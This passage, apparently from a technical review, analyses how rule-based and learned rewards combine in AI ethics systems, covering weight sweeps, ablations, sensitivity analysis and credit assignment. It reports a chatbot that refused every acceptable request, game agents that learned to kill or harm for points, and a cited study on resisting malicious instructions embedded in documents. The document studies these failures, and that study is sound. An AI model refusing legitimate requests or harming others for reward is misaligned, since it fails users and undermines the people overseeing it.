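A weight of α = 0.5 corresponds to quite different shares of the full effect, depending on the outcome. At that weight, the agents have lost about 80 per cent of the points that separate the original agent from a random one. Physical harm has also fallen by about 80 per cent of its total drop, but killing by only 55 per cent. (Elsewhere the paper gives physical harm as 104 at α = 0.5 and 91 at α = 1, without explaining the difference. Those figures would make its share 85 per cent.)

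The killing figures vary widely across games. At α = 0 their standard deviation is 190, larger than their mean, so the rise between α = 0.4 and 0.5 may be due to chance. Mujtaba and colleagues also suspect that the killing classifier is unreliable, since it had few examples of killing to learn from.

#### How sharpness affects the curve

The sharpness of the two probability distributions may partly explain this. A sharp distribution puts nearly all the probability on one action, and a flat one spreads it evenly. Mujtaba and colleagues turn scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises *e* to the power of each score and rescales the results to add up to 1. If two actions' scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring one is 2.7 times as likely. If they differ by 5, it is 148 times as likely. Sharpness therefore depends on the size of the underlying scores, and α does not equalise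 it between the two distributions.

If an agent samples its actions from the mixture, each action's probability changes linearly from P_game to P_ethics as α rises, so exactly half the change has happened at α = 0.5. Sharpness therefore can't explain an early or late effect at any single decision. But many rewards in a game require several good moves in a row.

Suppose a reward requires five correct choices between two actions, and the classifier gives each action equal probability. A game policy that chooses correctly 95 per cent of the time earns the reward in 77 per cent of attempts at α = 0, 20 per cent at α = 0.5 and 3 per cent at α = 1. More than three-quarters of the drop occurs by α = 0.5. If the game policy chooses correctly only 60 per cent of the time, the success rate falls from 8 per cent to 5 and then 3, with 59 per cent of the drop occurring by α = 0.5.

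Sharpness would matter even more if the agent always took the most probable action. If the game policy gives A 90 per cent and B 10 per cent, and the classifier gives A 40 per cent and B 60 per cent, the gaps are 0.8 and 0.2, and the choice flips from A to B at α = 0.8. If the two gaps were swapped, the choice would flip at α = 0.2.

#### Less killing with the classifier reversed

The curves probably also start steeply because raising α, besides bringing in the classifier, interrupts a policy that had learned to win points partly by harming people. Almost any interruption might make such a policy less harmful.

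Mujtaba and colleagues provide the evidence to check this, because they also ran the agents with the classifiers reversed, so that they favoured harm. With α at 0.2 and the classifier pushing towards killing, the killing score was 117. That is above the 104 for an agent steered away from killing, but well below the original agent's 162. So most of the early fall happened whichever way the classifier pushed. (A few extreme games could also have inflated the original 162.)

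Comparing the two directions at the same α gives a better estimate of the classifier's own effect. The difference in killing is 13 points at α = 0.2, 38 at 0.4, 56 at 0.6 and 70 at 0.8. For physical harm, the differences at the same values are 16, 40, 58 and 70. By this measure, the classifiers' influence grows fairly steadily with α, and the two harms look much more alike than they did in the original sweep.

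The sweep can also lead readers to overestimate how many game points an agent must give up to avoid killing. When Mujtaba and colleagues trained agents with Pan and colleagues' artificial conscience, the killing score was 102, about the same as for the mixture at α = 0.5, but the agents earned 27.7 game points instead of 15.6. The curve from a sweep describes one way of blending, and a different way may offer better trade-offs in the same games.

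### How much weight does ethical behaviour need?

A designer may care more about the smallest weight that makes a system behave ethically than about the whole curve. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) proves that whenever at least one ethical policy exists, there is a weight at which any policy that earns the most total reward is also ethically optimal. But the proof doesn't give a single number that works in every setting.

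Dargasz built an agent that reasons from explicit moral obligations and compared it with a method by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, using a robot that delivers packages across a bridge. The method leaves the reward for delivery unchanged and multiplies the moral rewards by an "ethical weight", which can be greater than 1. Dargasz calculated this weight for the robot.

A weight of 0.53 was enough for ethical behaviour if the robot always began from one particular state, but guaranteeing it from every state required a weight of 3.56. If the two weights are scaled to add up to 1, these are moral weights of about 0.35 and 0.78. The higher figure comes from a state in which the robot is about to deliver its package and has to turn back to rescue someone from the water. Someone who tested weights from only the first starting state could have chosen one far too low for this state.

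The required weight also changed with details of the map. It rose from 1.95 to 2.2 when a person fell into the water from a bridge instead of the shore. In another pair of maps, moving a person from blocking one bridge to blocking the other raised it from 1.95 to 2.49. The calculation had not finished after two hours on a map with more people and a 9 by 9 grid instead of 7 by 7.

A guaranteed weight has to cover the worst state, however rare, so a lower weight may still do well in practice. Dargasz trained an agent on the original map with a weight of 3.45, slightly below the calculated minimum. In 1,000 test episodes, the agent pushed nobody off the bridge and rescued someone in all 874 episodes in which someone fell in.

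Dargasz sees a further difficulty with flip points, since a change in the world can push a decision past a flip point even if the weight stays the same. An agent trained on weighted rewards might switch from waiting for a person to clear the bridge to pushing past them when the risk of drowning at each step rises from 10 to 11 per cent. Dargasz argues that such a small difference hardly justifies a change in moral priorities.

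The reason-based agent avoids such jumps by always putting rescue ahead of the duty not to push anyone. But it also ignores differences that plainly matter. In tests where the two duties conflicted, it saved 761 people out of 1,000 when the risk of drowning was 10 per cent a step and only 413 when the risk was 30 per cent, yet it pushed someone off the bridge about 450 times in each test. Few people would object to a threshold between those two risks. With a weighted sum, the problem is that the designer may not know where the threshold is, but they could find it by varying the risk of drowning while holding the weight fixed.

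### Trade-offs that no weight selects

Some reasonable options do not score highest at any weight. Suppose the assistant is choosing among a blunt truth, an evasive answer and a comforting lie.

| Reply | Rule score | Learned score |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt truth | 0 | 0.2 |
| Evasive answer | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Comforting lie | −1 | 1.0 |

The evasive answer is a compromise, since each of the other replies is worse on one of the two scores. This puts it on the Pareto frontier, the set of options that no alternative beats on one score without losing on the other. But no weight would make the assistant choose it, because it beats the truth only at weights below 0.375 and the lie only at weights above 0.5. A sweep of the weight would show the assistant switching directly from the lie to the truth at 0.444.

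If the learned component scored the evasive answer 0.7 instead of 0.5, that answer would win at every weight between 0.375 and 0.5. On a graph of the two scores, the line from the truth to the lie passes through a learned score of 0.6 at its midpoint. Some weight will select an option above this line, such as the evasive answer at 0.7, but no weighted sum can select an option below it, such as the evasive answer at 0.5.

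Das and Dennis (1997), in *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives*, gave a geometrical argument for why this happens. The result was already well known, and engineers who use weighted sums still face the same limitation. *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* (2026) repeats the warning for a weight that runs from 0.01 to 0.99. Trying more weights does not help. An investigator who sees only the lie and the truth in a sweep could wrongly conclude that no compromise was available.

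Das and Dennis also explain why evenly spaced weights can give a poor picture of a frontier that has no dent. Each weight corresponds to a point where the frontier has a particular slope, and slopes need not change evenly along a curve. Suppose the best achievable learned score is the square root of the severity of the rule violation, with severity between 0 and 1. Weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 all produce the most severe violation, while 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 all produce a severity below 0.05. Only 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 produce severities in between. An investigator can get a better picture by adding weights between neighbouring settings that give very different results.

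Randomising is one way around the dent. If the assistant told the truth half the time and lied the other half, its average scores would be −0.5 and 0.6, which beats the evasive answer. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) proves that the achievable averages form a shape without dents when a policy may choose at random. That guarantee does not extend to policies that always act the same way in the same state, which *Divide and Conquer* (2024) notes people often prefer for safety, accountability or interpretability.

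Whether the coin flip is better than the evasive answer depends on whether honesty to one customer makes up for a lie to another. Singh and colleagues argue that ethical harms do not cancel out in this way. When they plotted average game reward against average violations for their Craftax agents, those from a weight sweep and from three other training methods lay on the same frontier, but the methods distributed the violations differently across episodes. An agent with a low ethical weight of 0.1 killed more than one harmless animal in 13.8 per cent of episodes. An agent trained to kill at most one per episode exceeded that limit in 0.4 per cent, and its game reward was 34.2, against 35.3 for the low-weight agent. No weight in a linear sum can express a limit for each episode, so a sweep could find this policy only by chance, and a sweep that records only averages wouldn't show how the violations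 were distributed.

### Changing several settings at once

Designers usually choose other numbers besides the weight. These may include separate penalties for minor and serious violations, a threshold at which a classifier counts an action as harmful, and a setting that controls sharpness. A natural test, changing one setting at a time from the current values, can miss effects that appear only when two change together.

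In case 4, for example, the assistant rounds off the date when the weight is 0.7 and the penalty for the minor falsehood is 0.1. Raising only the weight to 0.75, or only the penalty to 0.15, doesn't change that choice. If the designer makes both changes, the weighted rule gap (0.1125) exceeds the weighted learned gap (0.10), and the assistant gives the exact date. Someone who tested the settings one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

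*How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (Saltelli and Annoni, 2010) makes a geometric case against one-at-a-time tests. It treats each combination of settings as a point in a cube, with the current values at the centre. Changing one setting moves the point straight towards the middle of a face, so every test lies inside the largest ball that fits in the cube and none reaches the corners, where several settings change together. The ball fills 79 per cent of the space with two settings (a circle in a square), 52 per cent with three and only 0.25 per cent with ten, which is why Saltelli (2016) wrote that a one-at-a-time test of ten settings leaves 99.75 per cent of the possible combinations unexplored.

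That percentage measures volume, and its importance depends on the system. If the effects of the settings add up, one-at-a-time tests will predict the corners correctly. But a system that picks the option with the highest total has many thresholds, and case 4 shows that two settings are enough to produce an interaction.

The remedy is global sensitivity analysis, which varies all the settings together across their whole ranges. The variance-based form asks how much of the variation in some outcome Y is due to each setting. It uses two measures named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol:

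first-order index of X = Var[E(Y | X)] / Var(Y)

total index of X = E[Var(Y | all settings except X)] / Var(Y)

The first-order index is the share of variance that X explains on its own. It has the same form as the correlation ratio Paruolo and colleagues used, but here X is a setting the investigator deliberately varies rather than an indicator. The total index is the share of variance that would remain, on average, if the investigator fixed every setting except X. It includes every interaction involving X, so a large difference between the two indices means that X matters mostly in combination with other settings.

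In case 4, let Y be 1 if the assistant gives the exact date and 0 if it rounds it off. Suppose the weight is equally likely to be 0.7 or 0.75, and the penalty is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.15. Only one of the four equally likely combinations makes Y equal to 1, so the variance of Y is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. The average of Y is 0 when the weight is 0.7 and 0.5 when it is 0.75. The variance of those two averages is 0.0625, so the weight has a first-order index of one-third. Its total index is two-thirds. The penalty has the same indices, and the remaining third of the variance comes from the interaction that the one-at-a-time test did not detect.

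These shares add up neatly because the investigator varied the weight and the penalty independently, unlike the correlated indicators in the country rankings.

A common method for estimating both indices needs N(k + 2) runs, where k is the number of settings and N is often a thousand or more. With N = 1,000, four settings take 6,000 runs. That is easy when each run only recomputes totals from stored scores, but usually infeasible when each run trains a new policy.

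The indices also depend on the ranges the investigator chooses. If the higher weight in the example had been 0.72 instead of 0.75, the assistant would have rounded off the date in all four combinations, leaving no variance to divide. The ranges should therefore cover the values a designer might seriously use. Even a thorough analysis measures how much the outcome depends on the settings, not how much a component contributes at the current settings.

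## What does removing one part reveal?

In an ablation, an investigator removes or neutralises one component and records what the system does without it. This is a counterfactual test of whether the component was necessary to a decision.

When two parts are blended at action time, the ends of a weight sweep already show the effect of removing either part. Removing the rules leads to the same choices as w = 0, and removing the learned component leads to the same choices as w = 1. At a weight of 0.7, the choice in a conflict case depends on the rules if the case's flip point is below 0.7 and on the learned component if it is above.

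The table applies both removals to the customer assistant.

| Case | Full blend | Without rules | Without learned component | Without either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | tie | tie |
| 2 | B | A | B | tie |
| 3 | B | B | B | tie |
| 4 | A | A | B | tie |

Removing the rules changes only case 2, where the assistant now tells the comforting lie. Removing the learned component makes the assistant give the exact date in case 4 and leaves case 1 tied, because both replies are true. Ties should be counted separately. If the code breaks them by taking the first option, the assistant will still pick A in case 1, and the learned component will wrongly appear to have had no effect there.

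By this measure, the rules were necessary in one of four decisions and the learned component in two, although the rules account for 74 per cent of the weighted gaps.

### Decisions that survive either removal

In Case 3, the assistant chooses the honest and kind reply over the cruel lie whichever component the investigator removes, because the remaining component also favors that reply. If the investigator removed both, the assistant would have no reason to avoid the lie. Someone who looked only at the two separate removals might therefore wrongly conclude that neither component matters in this case.

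Overdetermined decisions like this are common when the components are correlated. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.9, removing the rules would change about 10 decisions in 100, and removing the learned component would change about 4. The other 86 would stay the same whichever component was removed.

The remedy is to remove both components together, or to test each one alone. With two components, testing one alone is the same run as removing the other, so the investigator only has to read the results differently. In case 3, each component is sufficient and neither is necessary. (How to divide the credit between them is a separate problem.)

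When components duplicate each other, removing one at a time can hide their effect. Suppose the designer splits the rule component into two identical checkers, each with a weight of 0.35. In case 2, removing one checker leaves a weighted rule gap of 0.35 against a learned gap of 0.12, so the assistant still tells the truth. Each checker looks useless, but if the designer deleted both on that evidence, the assistant would tell the comforting lie. A complete test runs every combination of components, which takes 8 runs for three components and 1,024 for ten.

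*Task-Adaptive Rubrics for GUI Reward Modeling* (2026) gives a real example, though not a moral one. Its system uses two lists of criteria, one general and one specific to the task, to judge whether a software agent has completed a task on a computer. Removing either list alone lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, by 2.0 points. Removing both lowered it by 5.9 points, more than the 4.0 points the two separate losses add up to.

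### Zeros, averages and shuffled scores

An investigator can neutralise a component by setting its score to zero or to its average for every option. When the system takes the option with the highest total, both methods give the same choices, because adding the same constant to every total doesn't change which is highest.

They can disagree when the system's decision also depends on how high the total is. Suppose the assistant sends its best reply only if the total is at least 0.1, and otherwise passes the customer to a human colleague. With the full blend, the best reply meets that threshold in all four cases. Across the eight replies, the average rule score is −0.26 and the average learned score is 0.66.

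| Removal | Choice between replies | Replies sent |
|---|---|---|
| Rules set to 0 | case 2 changes | 4 of 4 |
| Rules set to average | case 2 changes | 0 of 4 |
| Learned score set to 0 | case 4 changes, case 1 ties | 0 of 4 |
| Learned score set to average | case 4 changes, case 1 ties | 4 of 4 |

Setting the rule score to zero is a natural way to simulate having no rules, because zero means no violations. On the learned score's scale, however, zero means that every reply is terrible. An investigator should therefore choose a replacement value that makes sense on the component's own scale, and should report cases where a score crosses a threshold separately from cases where the system's choice changes.

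In a third method, shuffling, the investigator gives each reply a rule score taken at random from another reply. This preserves the spread of the scores but breaks their connection to what the replies say, so the scores still influence decisions, but in arbitrary directions. If we shuffle the rule scores among the assistant's eight replies, an average of 1.5 of the four choices change, compared with one when we set the scores to zero. Even the choice in case 3 changes in 21 per cent of shuffles, whenever the honest reply receives a penalty for lying. Shuffling therefore measures how much damage wrong scores would do, which can be large even where the system doesn't need the scores.

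### Retraining without a component

When the parts of an objective are blended during training, the investigator has to train a second policy to test the effect of removing one. Singh and colleagues did this with their Craftax agents. The agent killed a harmless animal in 95 per cent of episodes without the ethical penalty and in about 1 per cent with it. Adding the penalty also reduced average game reward from 37.1 to 31.8.

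In another scenario, the same 10-point penalty applied to killing hostile creatures that were still more than five tiles away. The agent without a penalty almost never did this (about 14 times in a million steps), so removing the penalty could not reveal any effect. This null result arose because the scenario gave the agent little reason to make such attacks, and the penalty might well matter in a game that rewarded them.

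Removing a component from the scoring can also rank components differently than retraining without it. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) combined three scores for chatbot answers, none of them specifically moral: a checklist written for each prompt, an overall mark, and code that checks explicit constraints such as length. When they used the scores to pick the better of several existing answers, the overall mark alone got 80.0 on a standard benchmark and the checklist alone got 77.0. When they used them as training rewards, the two did equally well on one test of instruction-following (64.6 and 64.7), but on a writing test the model trained on the checklist scored 57.9 and the one trained on the overall mark scored 53.2. The benchmarks differ, so this isn't a pure comparison of methods. Still, a designer who dropped the checklist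 because it ranked answers less well would have lost the better training signal.

The code checks show how an average can hide the effect of a component that seldom applies. Removing them from the full blend lowered the ranking score by only 0.4 points overall, but by 2.7 points on prompts with precise instructions and not at all on mathematics and safety prompts. The loss on precise instructions rose to 4.6 points when the checklist was also absent, presumably because the checklist catches some of the same mistakes.

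Scale matters in retraining too. In *AutoRule*, Wang and Xiong (2025) trained a chatbot on a reward model's score plus a rule score, the fraction of a set of writing and conversation rules that each answer satisfied. They multiplied the rule score by ten to match the reward model's scale. This chatbot beat the starting model in 77.2 per cent of comparisons, against 75.9 per cent for one trained without the rules. Two versions without the multiplication, one of which also dropped an instruction to favour concise answers, won 75.7 and 74.6 per cent. Removing the rules from either of those versions would have made the rules look useless, when their score may only have been too small to affect training.

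Some researchers save computation by removing a component partway through training. *DR Tulu* (2025) trains an agent to write research reports, with rewards for meeting a rubric, citing sources and using the right format. Training split at step 650 into two runs, one with the citation reward and one without. By step 1,300 the run without it was slightly ahead, at 61.2 against 60.6, and the paper credits the rubric for the gains. But the agent had already trained on the citation reward for 650 steps, so the split shows only that it could do without that reward from then on. Similarly, the format reward reached its maximum early and stopped distinguishing between answers, so removing it late would make it look irrelevant even if it had taught the agent the format.

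A system trained on one component alone can behave very differently from one trained on the full blend. In *RLVP* (2026), agents trained on a penalty with no reward for completing the task had a success rate of zero in every run, because an agent that does nothing incurs no penalty. This result is weak evidence of how much the penalty contributes when combined with the task reward. Small differences between retrained systems also call for caution, because two runs with the same reward can differ by chance.

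### OpenAI's rule-based rewards

The fullest published example of a learned reward combined with rules is the work of Mu and colleagues at OpenAI, from November 2024. Their learned component was a reward model trained on human judgements of helpfulness, with no unsafe requests in its data. Their rules described how a chatbot should answer requests about crime, hate speech, erotic content and self-harm. The total reward for an answer c to a prompt p was

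R_total(p, c) = R_model(p, c) + Σ wᵢφᵢ(p, c)

Each φᵢ is a feature of the answer, usually the probability that a language model grader assigns to a simple statement about the answer, such as "it contains a short apology". The formula used between 18 and 23 features, depending on whether the right response was a firm refusal, a gentle refusal or an ordinary answer.

Mu and colleagues did not choose the weights by hand. They generated four answers to each of about 6,700 prompts, typically an ideal one, some flawed ones and one with forbidden content, and ranked them by the written policy. They then fitted the weights to minimise a hinge loss, which is the average over all ranked pairs of

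max(0, 1 + R_total(worse answer) − R_total(better answer))

The loss for a pair is zero when the better answer scores at least 1 point higher. If the reward model gives 2.0 to an answer with bomb-making instructions and 1.5 to a polite refusal, the rules must add 1.5 points more to the refusal than to the other answer to bring the loss to zero. The fitted weights therefore depend on the reward model's mistakes. A small weight may mean only that the reward model already penalises the fault, so the weight doesn't reliably show how much the designers care about the rule.

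#### A check before training

Before training anything, the researchers tested the reward on held-out answers by counting how often a flawed answer scored above the ideal one. For requests that called for a firm refusal, the reward model alone hardly separated ideal refusals from poor ones or from forbidden content. With the rules added, the error rate was 0.28 per cent for firm refusals, 0.51 per cent for gentle ones and 1.52 per cent for acceptable requests. Comparing the reward with and without the rules is an ablation that takes little compute, since it needs no retraining. But it covers only the prepared answers, and a policy may produce others during training.

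#### Results with and without the rules

In a blind evaluation, members of the research team judged 93.6 per cent of the chatbot's answers safe without the rules and 97.3 per cent safe with them. About four-fifths of the requests were acceptable, so the rules had few unsafe answers to prevent. The rules made a much bigger difference on 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, where they raised the share of safe answers from 69.3 to 96.0 per cent.

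The size of that gap depends on the grader. The WildChat figures come from the same kind of automated grader that supplied the training reward. Llama Guard, a separate safety classifier made by Meta, also showed a rise, from 85.7 to 95.2 per cent, but it was only about a third as large.

These comparisons also remove more than the rules. The chatbot without rules had never trained on the safety prompts, or on a set of ideal example answers that the other one had studied first. Mu and colleagues separated these influences using a smaller model. All figures are percentages. (The paper's appendix appears to swap the headings for the first two measures, so the table follows its text and graphs.)

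| Training | Safe answers | Acceptable requests answered | Firm refusals in ideal style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full blend | 94.5 | 93.7 | 76.7 |
| No rule reward | 89.2 | 95.6 | 0.0 |
| No reward model on safety prompts | 94.1 | 91.3 | 74.4 |
| No example answers | 95.8 | 88.8 | 61.7 |
| No rules, examples or safety prompts | 84.9 | 95.6 | 0.0 |

Removing only the rule reward lowered safety by 5.3 points, a little over half the gap between the first and last rows. It also eliminated the ideal refusal style. Removing the reward model on the safety prompts changed every measure by less than 3 points, not much more than the margin of error. On those prompts, the rule reward alone could produce nearly the same results, although the reward model still governed training on everything else.

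The example answers are partly redundant. Removing them from the full blend did not lower safety. Without the rule reward, however, adding the examples and safety prompts together raised safety from 84.9 to 89.2 per cent, so the two can provide some of the safety gain that otherwise comes from the rule reward.

The effect of removing the rules even changed direction with the reward model. With the helpfulness model, which made the chatbot slightly too compliant, removing the rules led it to answer a few more acceptable requests. Mu and colleagues also tried a more cautious reward model, trained partly on human safety ratings, and there removing the rules cut the share of acceptable requests answered from 91.7 to 75.3 per cent. The claim that the rules make the chatbot refuse more is therefore true only of the blend with the helpfulness model.

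They also tried setting the rule weights by hand, from +1 for an ideal answer to −1 for forbidden content. With these weights, 96.2 per cent of answers were safe, but only 2.9 per cent of refusals were in the ideal style. Multiplying the weights by ten raised these figures to 98.6 and 67.5 per cent, while the share of acceptable requests answered fell from 90.3 to 87.7 per cent. The smaller weights kept out most forbidden content but were far too small to teach the chatbot the ideal refusal style.

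#### Two cases of hidden dominance

In the first case, Mu and colleagues replaced the grader with much smaller language models. The rules then seemed mainly to reward refusal, whatever the written policy called for, and the trained chatbot refused in good style but too often. Its safety score stayed about the same for every size of grader, so an investigator who measured only safety would have missed the problem.

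The check before training would have revealed the problem. With the smallest grader, the combined reward scored a flawed answer above the ideal one in 5 per cent of comparisons on firm refusals, but in 33 per cent on acceptable requests.

The second case was the first chatbot that Mu and colleagues trained with human safety ratings, without any rule reward. It scored perfectly on safety but refused every acceptable request in the test set. Safety examples made up only 1 per cent of the reward model's training data. But just a third of the examples for acceptable requests included a refusal marked as bad, so the reward model trained on three times as many good refusals as bad ones. It scored needless refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. Mu and colleagues fixed the worst of this by adding badly rated refusals to the data for every acceptable request. A component's share of the training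 data can mislead in the same way as a nominal weight.

OpenAI has since changed its training so that a flat refusal is no longer the standard response to a risky request. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes the new method, used for GPT-5, which penalises unsafe answers in proportion to their severity and rewards help that stays within safe limits.

### Removal studies since 2025

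Several newer studies remove safety rewards one at a time. In *SafeCap* (2026), a model that answers questions about images lost 5.3 and 6.5 points of safety in two test modes when it trained without a reward for safe answers. It lost between 1.1 and 2.5 points when it trained without a reward for its image captions. *SAVeR²* (2026) finds that the most important part of its reward for reasoning models is the one that keeps malicious content out of both the reasoning and the answer. Rankings like these measure how necessary each part is while all the others remain in place, so they will understate the importance of any two parts that do the same job.

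The choice of training cases can remove a component of the objective without changing the formula. In *Identify, Classify, Act*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for following useful instructions that it found in documents and penalised it for following malicious ones. When the training documents contained only malicious instructions, the reward for following useful ones never applied. The model became very good at rejecting attacks but stopped following legitimate instructions. Training on useful instructions alone had the opposite effect.

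*Don't Walk the Line* (Ball and Haupt, 2025) tested all four combinations of two reward components for training chatbots that work behind a safety filter. Testing every combination makes overdetermination visible. One component was a reward model for general quality. The other was |t − 0.5|, where t is the filter's estimate of the probability that an answer is unsafe, so it rewarded answers that the filter could classify with confidence. A language model then rated the harmfulness of the whole system's output from 0 to 3.

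| Training reward | Qwen 0.5B | Qwen 7B | Gemma 9B | Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Reward model only | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Filter term only | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, removing either component from the blend makes no real difference, but removing both raises harmfulness from 0.04 to 0.19, so either component alone is enough to keep harmfulness low. The 14-billion-parameter model shows much the same pattern. Gemma differs because the reward model alone left it no safer than before. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences may be noise.

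The results for the smallest model are closer to hidden dominance. Trained on the filter term alone, it refused nearly everything, and its helpfulness fell from 2.13 to 1.40 on a scale from 1 to 4. With both components, its helpfulness was 2.26, close to the 2.38 with the reward model alone, and its harmfulness was similarly close. So the reward model seems to have driven the model's behavior under the blend, although both components had a coefficient of 1. This may be because the filter term can never exceed 0.5, while Ball and Haupt left the reward model's scores unscaled.

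A blend with twice the weight on the filter term performed almost identically. But the test used the 7-billion-parameter model, where either component alone already gave the same low harmfulness, so changing their relative weight was unlikely to have a measurable effect.

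## How can a single decision be credited to the parts?

Credit for a decision is easiest to divide when a system scores each option once and picks the best. Each component's contribution to choosing one option over another is then the difference between its scores for the two, multiplied by its weight. An agent that plans ahead also chooses actions for what they lead to, so a component's contribution depends on its expected future total, including penalties and rewards that may arrive many steps later.

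### Component values

Write Q(s, a) for the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action *a* in situation *s* and then follows its policy:

Q(s, a) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀ is the reward for this action, r₁ is the reward for the next one, and so on. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If each reward is a weighted sum of a rule score and a learned score, we can collect all the rule terms in one sum and all the learned terms in another. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so

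Q(s, a) = wQ_R(s, a) + (1 − w)Q_L(s, a)

where Q_R and Q_L are the expected future totals of the two components. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, prove this for any number of components. It holds only if every total assumes the same policy.

Case 4, in which the customer assistant rounds off a date, can be extended so that each first reply leads to a second question. Rounding off the date leads to the hard question of case 2, a choice between a comforting lie and the blunt truth. Giving the exact date leads to an easy question, whose best answer breaks no rule and has a learned score of 0.8. The rules have a weight of 0.7 and there is no discounting. The assistant will tell the truth at the hard question, as it did in case 2.

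| First reply | Q_R | Q_L | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (rounded date) | −0.1 | 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4 | 0.35 |
| B (exact date) | 0 | 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3 | 0.39 |

The assistant now gives the exact date. The weighted rule gap is still 0.07, but the weighted learned gap has shrunk from 0.12 to 0.03, because the kinder first reply leads to a less pleasant second one.

Suppose an engineer trains Q_L separately, assuming that later replies will maximise the learned score alone. Q_L for the rounded date becomes 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8 and the weighted total becomes 0.47, so the assistant rounds off the date. That total includes the kindness of a lie that the assistant would never tell under the full blend.

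Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, found this fault in an existing method that learns each component's value independently. They tested it in a small grid world with gold, treasure, cliffs and a monster. When the agent stood directly below a treasure worth 15 points, it walked into a wall until the episode ended. The component values showed that the agent valued this move as if it would lead to both the treasure and the gold. Taking the treasure would end the episode, but the separately trained gold value was calculated as if the agent would collect gold after any other move.

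Juozapaitis and colleagues instead have every component learn what would follow from the action with the best overall total. They prove that this method converges to an optimal policy and to the correct component values when the agent can store a value for every situation and action in a table. In the grid world, where they could calculate the true values exactly, their method's errors fell almost to zero, while those of the independent method stayed large.

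Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, train a separate predictor for each source of reward alongside the agent. Each predictor's formula assumes that later actions will maximise only its own source, so the predictions are not shares of the agent's Q-value. Even so, people who saw explanations based on these predictions guessed the agent's next moves better than people who saw other standard explanations.

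### Reasons for preferring one action to another

Once an agent has component values, an investigator can compare any two actions component by component. Juozapaitis and colleagues call the result a reward difference explanation. For component c it is

Δ_c = Q_c(s, a₁) − Q_c(s, a₂)

with the weight already included in Q_c. A positive Δ_c is a reason for a₁ and a negative one is a reason for a₂. For a system that does not plan ahead, these differences are simply the weighted gaps.

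The list gets long when there are many components, so Juozapaitis and colleagues shorten it to a minimal sufficient explanation. Suppose an assistant with five components prefers reply A to reply B.

| Component | Weighted difference, A minus B |
|---|---|
| Honesty rule | +0.40 |
| Considerateness | +0.35 |
| Brevity | +0.05 |
| Privacy rule | −0.45 |
| Speed | −0.05 |

The total disadvantage of A is

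d = sum of |Δ_c| over the negative components = 0.50

The positive part of the explanation is the smallest set of positive components whose sum exceeds d. Honesty alone gives 0.40, which is too little. Honesty and considerateness together give 0.75, so they form the set.

The negative part shows why every member of that set was needed. Remove the smallest member and add up the rest:

v = 0.75 − 0.35 = 0.40

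The next step is to find the smallest set of negative components whose combined size exceeds v. Privacy alone is enough, at 0.45. The explanation is therefore that A is better on honesty and considerateness, and needs both advantages because B is much better on privacy. It doesn't need to mention brevity or speed.

Privacy had the largest difference but favoured the reply that lost, so an investigator who looked only for the largest difference would have picked a component that opposed the choice. A minimal sufficient explanation is a short argument for the decision, but it does not give each component a share of the credit. It also simplifies nothing when the blend has only two components.

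Juozapaitis and colleagues used these explanations on Lunar Lander, a simulation in which an agent fires engines to land a spacecraft. A safe landing earns 100 points and a crash loses 100. The agent also receives smaller shaping rewards along the way for staying upright, slowing down and approaching the pad. These shaping rewards almost entirely determined the agent's decisions, even close to the ground, where the researchers expected the crash penalty to matter most.

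This looks like hidden dominance in a non-moral blend, but it concerns individual decisions by an agent that already lands well. If the agent will probably land safely whichever engine it fires next, the landing and crash components are nearly the same for every option. Those components could still have been essential in training.

### How much a component moves the preferred action

Many robots choose from a continuous range, such as how hard to turn a joint, instead of from a short list. For these, MacGlashan and colleagues, working at Sony AI, measure a component's influence by how far the preferred action moves when the component is removed:

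influence of component i = ‖best action − best action without i‖

Ideally, the investigator would train a new policy without the component and compare it with the original. To avoid retraining, MacGlashan and colleagues use the component values they already have, leave one out of the sum, and compare the best actions with and without it.

Even finding the best action can be slow, so they make a further approximation. They start from the policy's current action, calculate the direction in which Q rises most steeply (its gradient, written ∇Q), and see how much a small step in that direction changes when they leave out the component:

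influence of component i ≈ λ‖∇Q − ∇Q₋ᵢ‖

Here λ is the step size and Q₋ᵢ is the total without component i. The two totals differ only by wᵢQᵢ, so for a positive weight the component's influence equals λwᵢ‖∇Qᵢ‖, the step size times the weight times the steepness of the component's value. Dividing each influence by their sum gives the fractional influences, which add up to 1.

MacGlashan and colleagues illustrate the measure with three components. Component 2 has high influence because removing it would move the preferred action towards the peak of component 1. Component 1 has little influence because component 2 outweighs it. Component 3 adds a large value, but nearly the same amount for every action, so removing it hardly changes which action the agent prefers.

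The gradient version has a weakness when a blend has exactly two components. Suppose a car's rule component scores a speed by minus its squared distance from 30 km/h, and the learned component does the same for 40 km/h. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the best speed is 33 km/h. Removing the rules moves it by 7, to 40, and removing the learned component moves it by 3, to 30, so the influences are 70 and 30 per cent. But at 33 km/h the weighted slopes are both 4.2 (0.7 × 2 × 3 and 0.3 × 2 × 7), so the gradient version gives each component 50 per cent.

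When there are only two components, their gradients must cancel at any peak inside the permitted range, so an investigator should compare the best actions instead. Gradients are more informative when there are several components, or when the policy is still some way from a peak, as it often is early in training.

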